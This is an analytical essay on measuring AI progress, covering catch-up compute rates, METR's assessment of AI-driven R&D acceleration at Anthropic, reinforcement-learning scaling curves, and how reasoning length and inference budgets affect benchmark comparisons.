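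Distillation is therefore hard to classify. Ho and colleagues left out models they believed to be distilled, because the final training run doesn't include the teacher's compute. MIRI's analysis included them, arguing that developers will normally have existing models to help train new ones. Including them makes sense for forecasting how soon others will match today's best model. But if a model trained with little compute needs a teacher trained with much more, its own training compute is a poor guide to how much is needed to surpass today's best model. The choice made little difference to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which was 5 times a year with distilled models and 6 times without. They also say that it is often impossible to tell from public information which models were distilled.

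Errors in the compute estimates probably make catch-up look faster than it is. A model sets a record when its estimated compute is low, so the method tends to select models whose compute is underestimated. An early version of MIRI's analysis estimated the rate at about 200 times a year, because it included a few models with compute figures the author now considers wrong.

### Does reasoning count as progress?

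A critic in the comments under MIRI's post argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, accounted for most of the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable and gave other reasons to think it overestimates progress. Developers may increasingly train models for the benchmarks, benchmark questions may leak into training text, and later models are more likely to have had reasoning training.

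The author accepted the problems of targeted training and leaked questions but questioned the objection to reasoning. The author argued that one could equally object to an analysis of 2008 to 2015 because later models were more likely to use a new network design, and "that's algorithmic progress for ya". (The comment's example is the transformer, which only appeared in 2017.) The critic replied that catch-up progress was supposed to measure the cost of getting a benefit. Training compute used to be a good guide to that cost, but with reasoning models, some of the cost moves to inference.

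Both views seem right, but they concern different quantities. Reasoning training lowers the *training compute* needed for a given score, just as the transformer did, but models trained this way can also need 10,000 tokens of working before each answer, which the transformer did not require. MIRI's author considers inference costs small enough to ignore for dangerous abilities, and cites a study in which a successful cyberattack cost about $24. The critic thinks these costs matter for ordinary economic uses.

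The author and the critic made fairly similar forecasts for the year ahead. The author forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient model from September 2025, would fall 20-fold by September 2026. The critic forecast a 13-fold fall but added that such a forecast would tend to overstate real catch-up progress. The author's 80% interval for the overall rate, 2 to 200 times, summarizes the evidence more fairly than the range of 16 to 60.

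### Training for the test

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train models for particular benchmarks. They split recent benchmarks into those for which a major developer had published a score and those for which none had, then estimated each model's ability separately on each set. Developers have more reason to train for the first set, since they advertise those scores. On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on that set, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this one could easily be due to chance.

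The difference is only about two and a half months of progress at the frontier, but with k at 0.168, it is equivalent to doubling effective compute. Even a modest amount of targeted training would therefore cause a substantial error in an estimate of effective compute. The test could also miss targeting that raises scores on both sets, for example if a developer buys thousands of practice problems that resemble benchmarks in general.

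### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the ability of the best models over time, and the lines met in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before that and by 0.69 afterwards. This doesn't prove that progress accelerated, because when they applied the same procedure to simulated data with no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average. Still, METR's measurements of time horizons showed a similar speed-up in 2024.

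Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that separate trends for models with and without reasoning fit the data best on three of four measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns against attributing the jump to any one change, because developers increased inference compute, reinforcement learning and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months.

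Astra's score suggests that OpenAI's models have kept improving at the faster pace but have not sped up further. Astra scored 17 ECI points higher than GPT-5 about 13 months later, a rate of roughly 16 points a year. The faster pace of 0.69 units a year is also equivalent to about 16 ECI points a year. However, two models are weak evidence for a trend, and Anthropic's internal data look different.

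### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses data that outsiders normally don't see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks at Anthropic and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

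Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the ratio at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

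In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers these unreleased models decisive. He thinks the internal results rule out the explanation that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, which one could still argue from public models alone.

Bot Mutiny reports estimates of the acceleration ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration, but if rivals tune their models more, Anthropic's own series may be the better guide.

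The baseline could also be a problem, because METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But most of that baseline falls in the period when Ho and colleagues found faster progress across the field, so any unusual slowness would have to be specific to Anthropic. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. That explanation fits both the lower figure of 1.4 and the steady pace of OpenAI's releases.

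### Why internal compute data matter

METR is confident that faster growth of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly reach this conclusion, because they see a model's scores but not the compute used to train it. A sudden jump in scores might come from a better method or from an unusually large training run.

The equation C = k ln F + b can be used to separate the contributions of training compute and better methods. Suppose ability had been growing by 0.55 units a year, with 0.25 from more compute and 0.30 from better methods. At 1.9 times the pace, it would grow by about 1.05 units a year. If compute is still growing at the same rate, it still contributes 0.25, so better methods must now contribute about 0.80. The part of progress that doesn't come from training compute would have sped up 2.7-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for the total.

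In units of compute, this would mean that the yearly saving from better methods had risen from about 6-fold to about 110-fold, which is hard to believe as a literal statement about Anthropic's training methods. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the saving would be about 22-fold. Perhaps k is higher for Anthropic's recent models than it was for Llama, or the index is rising partly for reasons that have little to do with general ability. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

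METR's conclusion is consistent with causes other than AI. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, bought better data or used more compute for experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

### The 80% attribution

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, it would have been about 1.2 times without AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The share due to AI has grown since then.

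METR reached 80% partly on evidence it couldn't discuss publicly. The internal compute data ruled out one major alternative. In interviews, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and doesn't yet make the most important contributions on its own. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae writes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

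Outsiders can't check the rest of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz reports that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

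Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also called them commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The published figures are good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster. The 80% figure is an informed guess by people who also saw information they could not publish.

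### Benchmarks and real research tasks

Naam doubts that benchmark gains carry over to real work and tests this with data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published its models' success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths in September 2026, and a longer series in November. After adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, Naam estimates that by October, OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. For Google's models, the figure was about nine minutes.

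Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. Estimates based on this rule are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly nine and six hours, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. An expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast, and someone at OpenAI working on their own project is probably closer to the expert. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- to fourfold, which unclear goals or messy surroundings could plausibly explain.

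A constant gap would not distort comparisons between models, because overstating every model's horizon 33-fold would leave the ratio between an old model and a new one correct. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

Four months is a short time to establish this, since the benchmark trend implies only about one doubling in that period. The mix of tasks may also have changed. As models improve, researchers have reason to give them harder and less clearly defined work, so the success rate at a given task length could stay flat even as the models get better. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem.

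Naam's data still give a reason to be cautious about the estimate that GPT-5 has about 500 times GPT-4's effective compute. The estimate comes entirely from tests with clear goals and easily checked answers, the kind of task reinforcement learning can most easily train for. On open-ended research, the equivalent increase in compute could be much smaller.

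## Evidence from reinforcement-learning training curves

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divided GPT-5's training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). The split wouldn't matter if a FLOP of RL improved a model about as much as a FLOP of pretraining. If not, an effective-compute figure needs at least a stable conversion rate between the two. Most of the public evidence on this comes from training curves, which plot a model's score against the compute used for its RL.

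### A curve with a ceiling

Under a power law, pretraining loss can keep falling over many orders of magnitude of compute. For RL, researchers usually measure the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that are correct. This rate can't exceed 100% and often levels off well below that.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

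R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. In most of the larger runs, B was between 1.6 and 2.4. When B is 1.9, a model needs only about ten times the compute to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain.

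Pretraining loss also has a limit, the irreducible loss, but that limit depends on the test text, so a better training method can't change it. The ceiling A, by contrast, can change with the model, the training recipe or the set of problems used for training.

### Predicting the end of a run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and, at regular intervals during the run, had the model attempt each one 16 times.

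Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training is less regular, and predicted a ceiling of 64.5% for the pass rate. The run levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data did worse. It predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, or 74% if the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours.

The test was not very demanding, though. On the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by the end. The curve predicted that improvement would nearly stop, which is useful to know but doesn't show that anyone can forecast a run a hundred times larger. A second test, on Meta's larger sparse model Llama 4 Scout, fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the curve up to 45,000. By 16,000 GPU-hours, that model had already made about 90% of its gain.

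The runs were also small by the standards of leading developers. At 10% utilisation, 100,000 GPU-hours on these chips come to about 9e22 FLOP. The estimates for GPT-5 imply 50 to 370 times as much RL compute.

### When more compute can't close the gap

Khatri and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with an output limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. This raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5% and C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, while B hardly changed (1.92 and 1.89). They don't list the starting pass rate, R₀, so the following example assumes 30% for both runs.

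With the shorter limit, after 10,000 GPU-hours, (2,542/10,000)^1.92 is about 0.072. The model has made 1/1.072, or 93%, of its possible gain of 31 points, so it scores about 59%. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate with 14,000-token limit | Pass rate with 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 45% |
| 40,000 | 61% | 62% |
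| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

Stopping both runs at 10,000 GPU-hours would make the longer limit look like a bad idea. Khatri and colleagues found that several methods looked better at small compute budgets but worse at large ones.

The example also shows a problem with the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which changes with the pass rate used for the comparison. The run with the shorter limit reaches 50% after about 3,500 GPU-hours and the run with the longer limit after 13,400, so the longer limit has a CEG of about 0.26. At a pass rate of 60%, its CEG is about 0.5. At 63%, it is infinite, because the run with the shorter limit never reaches that rate. In pretraining, a worse method can usually match a better one with enough extra compute, even if the amount needed is impractically large. If the worse method follows an S-curve with a lower ceiling, extra compute may never close the gap.

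The difference between these two ceilings is not much larger than the 2-point error margin that Khatri and colleagues estimate from repeated runs. Other changes had larger effects. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised a simpler recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function, which determines how the model learns from its attempts, also raised the ceiling considerably, and larger batches helped.

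Some choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts or how to normalise the rewards, mostly affected speed. The paper is less consistent about dropping problems the model has already mastered and about how the chips coordinate generating attempts with training on them. According to its summary, both mainly affect speed, but some of its experiments show higher ceilings from both.

Part of the explanation may be that the choices depend on each other. When Khatri and colleagues started from their complete recipe and reversed one choice at a time, nearly all the versions had ceilings within the error margin. Even the arithmetic fix hardly mattered for the smaller model, although it still helped Scout. Giving each choice a fixed number of points and adding them up would therefore be wrong.

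Another problem is that the compute axis measures GPU-hours rather than FLOP. One of the largest gains in speed came from reducing idle time by sending updates to the chips that generate attempts as soon as the updates were ready. Part of the resulting saving in GPU-hours would disappear on a chart of pass rate against FLOP.

### Better base models learn more from RL

RL teaches a model by comparing its successful attempts at a problem with its failed ones. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. If a developer samples 16 attempts per problem, a base model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will have at least one success on 81% of problems, while a model that succeeds on one in a thousand will have one on only 1.6%. Attempts use compute whether or not the model learns from them, so a better base model can learn more from the same amount of RL.

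Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how this changes with model size. They trained 63 models on mathematics, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the failure rate, L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here k is the rate at which a model with N parameters learns from additional compute, and E(N) sets the level of its curve, not the irreducible loss. K_max is the upper limit on k, and a model of size N₀ learns at half that rate. If N₀ were 8 billion, for example, models with 8 billion, 32 billion and 72 billion parameters would learn at 50%, 80% and 90% of the maximum rate, respectively.

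Larger models learned faster, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one for the same total compute, because each of its training steps used less compute, so it could take more of them. A fit to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted well how fast the 72-billion model learned.

A base model's quality depends on more than its size. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 and found the same kind of curve. But with the same RL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

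A power law for the failure rate implies that enough RL would bring it close to zero, but this prediction failed in the 100,000-GPU-hour run. The two papers may describe different parts of the curve. Tan and colleagues say the steady trend holds while performance is rising rapidly, and their formula probably shouldn't be used beyond that phase.

The benefit of a given RL run depends heavily on the base model. With the recipe from Khatri and colleagues, Scout's ceiling was 71%, ten points above the smaller model's, and Scout passed that model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra pretraining.

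The choice of problems also matters. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips to study how to divide an RL budget, with three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute as the total number of attempts, which is problems per batch times attempts per problem times updates. As the budget grew, it was better to make more attempts per problem, up to a point.

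In the main experiments, "easy" problems were those the base model already solved in 30% to 60% of its attempts, and "hard" problems were those it solved in at most about 6%. On easy problems, additional attempts mainly made the model more reliable, so that it solved the same problem in four out of four tries. On hard problems, they mainly helped it solve more problems at least once in four tries. The same RL budget on the same problems can therefore make one base model more reliable and help another solve more of them, because a problem that is easy for one may be hard for the other.

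The value of another 1e24 FLOP of RL depends on how good the base model is, how suitable the problems are and how close the model already is to its ceiling. This is the main reason not to add RL and pretraining compute together, since a sum assumes that the extra RL compute is worth the same whatever came before it.

### A test from outside language models

The boldest predictions are about agents that play video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to runs of up to 1e17 FLOP in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, and tested the predictions at ten times that compute. They predicted the average game score poorly but did better with Elo, a rating system from chess. To calculate Elo, they had every agent play the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

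At ten times the compute, the Elo predictions were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times the compute, with one large run per game, they were about 11 points too high. That hundredfold extrapolation is far longer than in either test on language models, though the agents in these games are much simpler.

An Elo rating only ranks an agent relative to the others in the comparison, so a predictable rise doesn't show how many useful tasks the agent can do. In Craftax, a larger model was ahead at 1e14 FLOP, fell behind a smaller one at 3e14 and was ahead again at 1e15. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents stopped fighting enemies while learning to enter a dungeon, which let the smaller model reuse its capacity. They doubt that a single scaling law can cover every RL environment, and there is no obvious reason to expect one for language models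 either.

### An exchange rate from OpenAI's charts

OpenAI published two charts with o1, its first reasoning model, that allow a comparison at much larger scale. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, one against RL compute and the other against the compute used to answer each question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads from the charts that 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so matching the improvement from answering compute would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more RL compute.

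The 10,000-fold figure is rounded up. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, gaining 60 points would take about 4,000 times the compute. But a later OpenAI chart supports a figure of this size. It shows scores for o1 and its successor o3 on another version of the exam rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude.

Ord also finds that o3, which had about ten times as much RL compute as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. This matches the rule that a tenfold increase in RL compute should be worth about a threefold increase in tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's figure, and a change of base model could also have contributed.

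The slope is surprisingly shallow compared with the results of Khatri and colleagues. If a pass rate follows an S-curve from 0 to 100%, going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, where B sets the curve's steepness. B would have to be about 0.3 for this to take 10,000 times as much compute. With a B of 1.9, it would take only about four times as much.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's line spans several S-curves. A developer that increases RL compute 10,000-fold will probably also add new problems and allow longer answers, and each change can raise the curve's ceiling. Joining the upper parts of several steep S-curves would give a much flatter line. Outputs also tend to get longer during RL, so each training step uses more compute. If output length grew in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute would allow only 10 times as many steps, which alone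 could halve the slope.

Ord links the poor returns to the fact that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. However, a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic chart. The disadvantage would have to grow during training to flatten the curve.

### How far the exchange rate survives

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, that the charts contain few points, and that the slopes may depend on details outsiders can't see. The first objection is now mostly resolved, because Ord's revised paper reproduces a version from OpenAI with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms that both span about a factor of 100. The shortage of data is still a problem, because the additional points in the o3 chart come from the same company and the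 same kind of exam.

Epoch AI's more important objection is that better RL methods can change the slope. It points out that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues had a slope more than twice that of GRPO, an earlier method DeepSeek had used. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its own curve, the 10,000 would fall to 100, and extra RL compute would be as effective as extra compute for answering. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute carefully for o1 and o3, when RL was a small share of the total cost.

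This is a good reason not to apply the 10,000 figure to models from 2026, but it doesn't show that the slope has doubled. The comparison with GRPO comes from much smaller runs, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The steeper curve also levelled off at a pass rate of 61%, so it provides little evidence about how much compute a higher pass rate would take.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more compute for answering. Combining this with the o1 slopes, he estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This figure is much less reliable, because an error in either step changes the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as answering does, instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall to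 about 32,000-fold.

His argument about the compute required holds up better because it does not depend on the exact slope. Scaling up RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a small share of it. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Better methods may make that increase more valuable, but they can't reduce the compute it adds. DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues, but a chart from xAI suggests that by July 2025 Grok 4 used about as much for RL as for pretraining.

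RL also can't always be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference compute. Epoch AI agrees that adding inference compute is often more efficient than RL for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it says RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, the exchange rate is infinite, as it was above the lower ceiling in the example.

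### Converting RL into effective compute

A developer could still convert RL gains into equivalent pretraining compute for one base model and one kind of task. Suppose base models trained with 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP score 20%, 30% and 40% on a set of mathematics problems without RL. If RL raises the middle model from 30% to 60%, the trend implies that pretraining alone would have needed 1e28 FLOP to match it, a CEG of 1,000. If the same RL raises the smallest model only from 20% to 35%, its CEG is about 32. The larger figure also depends on the trend continuing two orders of magnitude beyond the data.

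The CEG would be different again for programming problems. If each tenfold increase in pretraining adds 10 points on them and the mathematics training adds 2, the CEG is only about 1.6. Averaging 1,000 and 1.6 would not describe the model's gain on either kind of task. Such differences are realistic, since Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

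Anyone who includes RL in an effective-compute figure should therefore name the base model and the task family. If they can't, it is better to report RL separately. Outsiders have neither GPT-5's base model nor its scores before RL, so they can't convert its RL compute into effective compute. They can estimate from prediction loss that the base model has 1.5 to 8 times GPT-4's effective compute, and list the RL compute separately as between 4.5e24 and 3.3e25 FLOP.

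## Evidence from varying how long a model reasons

Outsiders can't see how much reinforcement learning (RL) GPT-5 had, but they can often control how long a model reasons. Many developers let users switch reasoning off, choose an effort level or set a token budget, which limits the tokens the model may generate on one task. Researchers can run one model on the same tasks at several settings and plot its score against the tokens it used. Because the model's parameters don't change, differences along this curve come from test-time reasoning alone.

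### One score is one point on a curve

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines such a curve as performance on a set of tasks at each budget, and adds that the curve doesn't have to rise. The extra tokens can go into one long chain of thought, into several complete answers from which the system picks one, or into a search that extends only the most promising unfinished attempts.

A published benchmark score is usually one point on the curve. Suppose two models have these invented scores:

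| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 75% |

If one developer publishes the older model's score at 1,000 tokens and another publishes the newer model's score at 100,000, the improvement looks like 45 points. When both models have the same token budget, the improvement is 5, 10 or 25 points, depending on the size of that budget. Readers therefore need to know the budget even when the comparison is fair.

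McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured curves like these at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI. They ran all six in the same harness on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Published evaluations typically allow far fewer tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they typically allow about 64,000, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million.

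Scores on that exam, on FrontierMath and on a test of command-line work kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual size. As in the invented table, newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the improvement between generations.

The budgets are smaller than they look because they include input tokens, and a model working through many steps repeatedly rereads its earlier work. In one version of the experiment, the model could submit up to 999 times and learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, which is feedback few real users can give. Only 12 problems came from FrontierMath, so its curves are rough.

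McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. But two models that generate the same number of tokens can still use different amounts of compute, because a model with twice as many active parameters uses about twice as many FLOP per token.

### How Epoch AI arrived at a factor of ten

The estimate that reasoning is worth about ten times the pretraining compute comes from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model in that family would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is that amount divided by the training compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

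Suppose an ordinary model scores 50% and its reasoning counterpart scores 73%. If the S-curve relating score to compute reaches 73% at ten times the ordinary model's compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10. On the same curve, another 15 points, to 88%, would raise the CEG to 100.

For o1 and its likely predecessor GPT-4o, the CEG was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI also compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without a reasoning mode called extended thinking. The CEGs ranged from 1 to 100 across benchmarks and settings, with a central estimate of about 10.

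Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total difference of 20 to 60 times. Epoch AI attributed 3.7 Sonnet's improvement without extended thinking to training and the further improvement with it to test-time reasoning, and found that the two contributed about equally. If the total CEG were 10, each would account for a factor of roughly 3.

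Epoch AI calls parts of its method "quite suspicious". The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, so a model has no single value. Epoch AI also had to guess which non-reasoning model to compare with each reasoning model. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. Most other families had too few models to fit a curve.

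Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Later models in a family benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which makes the fitted curve too steep. Suppose half of the apparent benefit of compute in the example above came from better methods. Going from 50% to 73% with fixed methods would then take 100 times as much compute, and the CEG would be 100 instead of 10.

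The gain varies a lot by task. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CEG was four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems, as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed almost no improvement from reasoning. Models improved little at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. Math may benefit more because developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train for. But the reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, so ease of checking can't be the full explanation.

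### How much comes from longer answers

Toby Ord used the same Claude data to separate the two sources of improvement more carefully. For each benchmark, he drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths, then extended it back to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between the line and 3.5 Sonnet's score is the gain at equal length, which he attributes to RL. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

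| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the gain from training reasoning models with RL has come from the models using more tokens, which users pay for each time. He acknowledges that a straight line can't be right for scores near 0% or 100%, but finds that RL itself still accounts for the smaller share of the gain when he uses an S-shaped curve.

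Ord's result and Epoch AI's even split are easier to reconcile than they seem. On MATH level 5, a 28-point gain from answers about 30 times as long is roughly 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, doubling the tokens adds about 6 points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was about 12 points better than 3.5 Sonnet, half from training and half from its longer answers. Epoch AI counted that whole improvement as training. It also compared CEGs, whereas Ord compared percentage points, and the two scales can give different splits.

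Much of the gain seems to require both reasoning training and longer answers. 3.5 Sonnet did not get 30 times as many tokens in this comparison, and without reasoning training it might have used them poorly. Ord says that RL teaches a model to use longer chains of thought productively. A fairer test would let the older model write at length too, or answer each question 30 times and take the most common answer. If that raised its MATH score by 10 of the 28 points, the extra tokens alone would explain those 10, while the other 18 would also require the training.

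Effective compute counts the full gain, whatever each answer costs, although the gain at equal length is still the relevant figure for someone paying per token on a fixed budget.

Ord's decomposition also covers just one early reasoning model. It can't show whether later reasoning models improved by writing even more or by using the same number of tokens better. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at a much larger group of models, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Using benchmark scores on a log-odds scale, they fitted this equation with and without the last term:

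logit(score) = α + βt + γ log(price)

Here t is time and the price is what it cost to run the whole benchmark. β measures how fast scores improved overall, or how fast they improved at a constant price if the price term is included. Adding that term roughly halved β on GPQA Diamond. It made much less difference on competition mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs.

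This is almost the opposite of Ord's ranking, in which longer answers mattered most for competition mathematics and least for GPQA Diamond. Both can be true because Ord compared two consecutive Claude models, while the regression follows the field over about a year and a half, during which developers gave their models more RL and prices per token changed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL improved mathematics and programming without directly making inference more expensive. If so, longer answers explain most of the gain in mathematics from the first move to reasoning models, but a smaller share of later gains. However, the regression shows only a correlation, and its sample for SWE-bench Verified had just 19 models.

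### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task?

Models also use more tokens because people give them longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this shouldn't count as inference scaling, since a person also needs more time for a bigger job. It proposes measuring the AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task.

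Suppose a human charges $120 an hour. An older model completes one-hour tasks for $6 each, and a newer one completes four-hour tasks for $24 each. Spending per task has risen fourfold, but the AI still costs 5% of what the human does, so a developer could repeat that kind of progress many times. If the newer model instead needed $240 for a four-hour task, it would cost 50% of what the human does, and another tenfold increase in that share would make it five times as expensive as the human.

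Redwood Research expects each model to go through both phases. For short tasks, cost grows in proportion to task length, as it does for people. Beyond some length, each further improvement takes disproportionately more compute. More capable models stay in the first phase for longer. The essay illustrates this with invented data. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 extended the first phase in this way. It makes an exception for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of which probably depended on spending much more compute relative to human cost.

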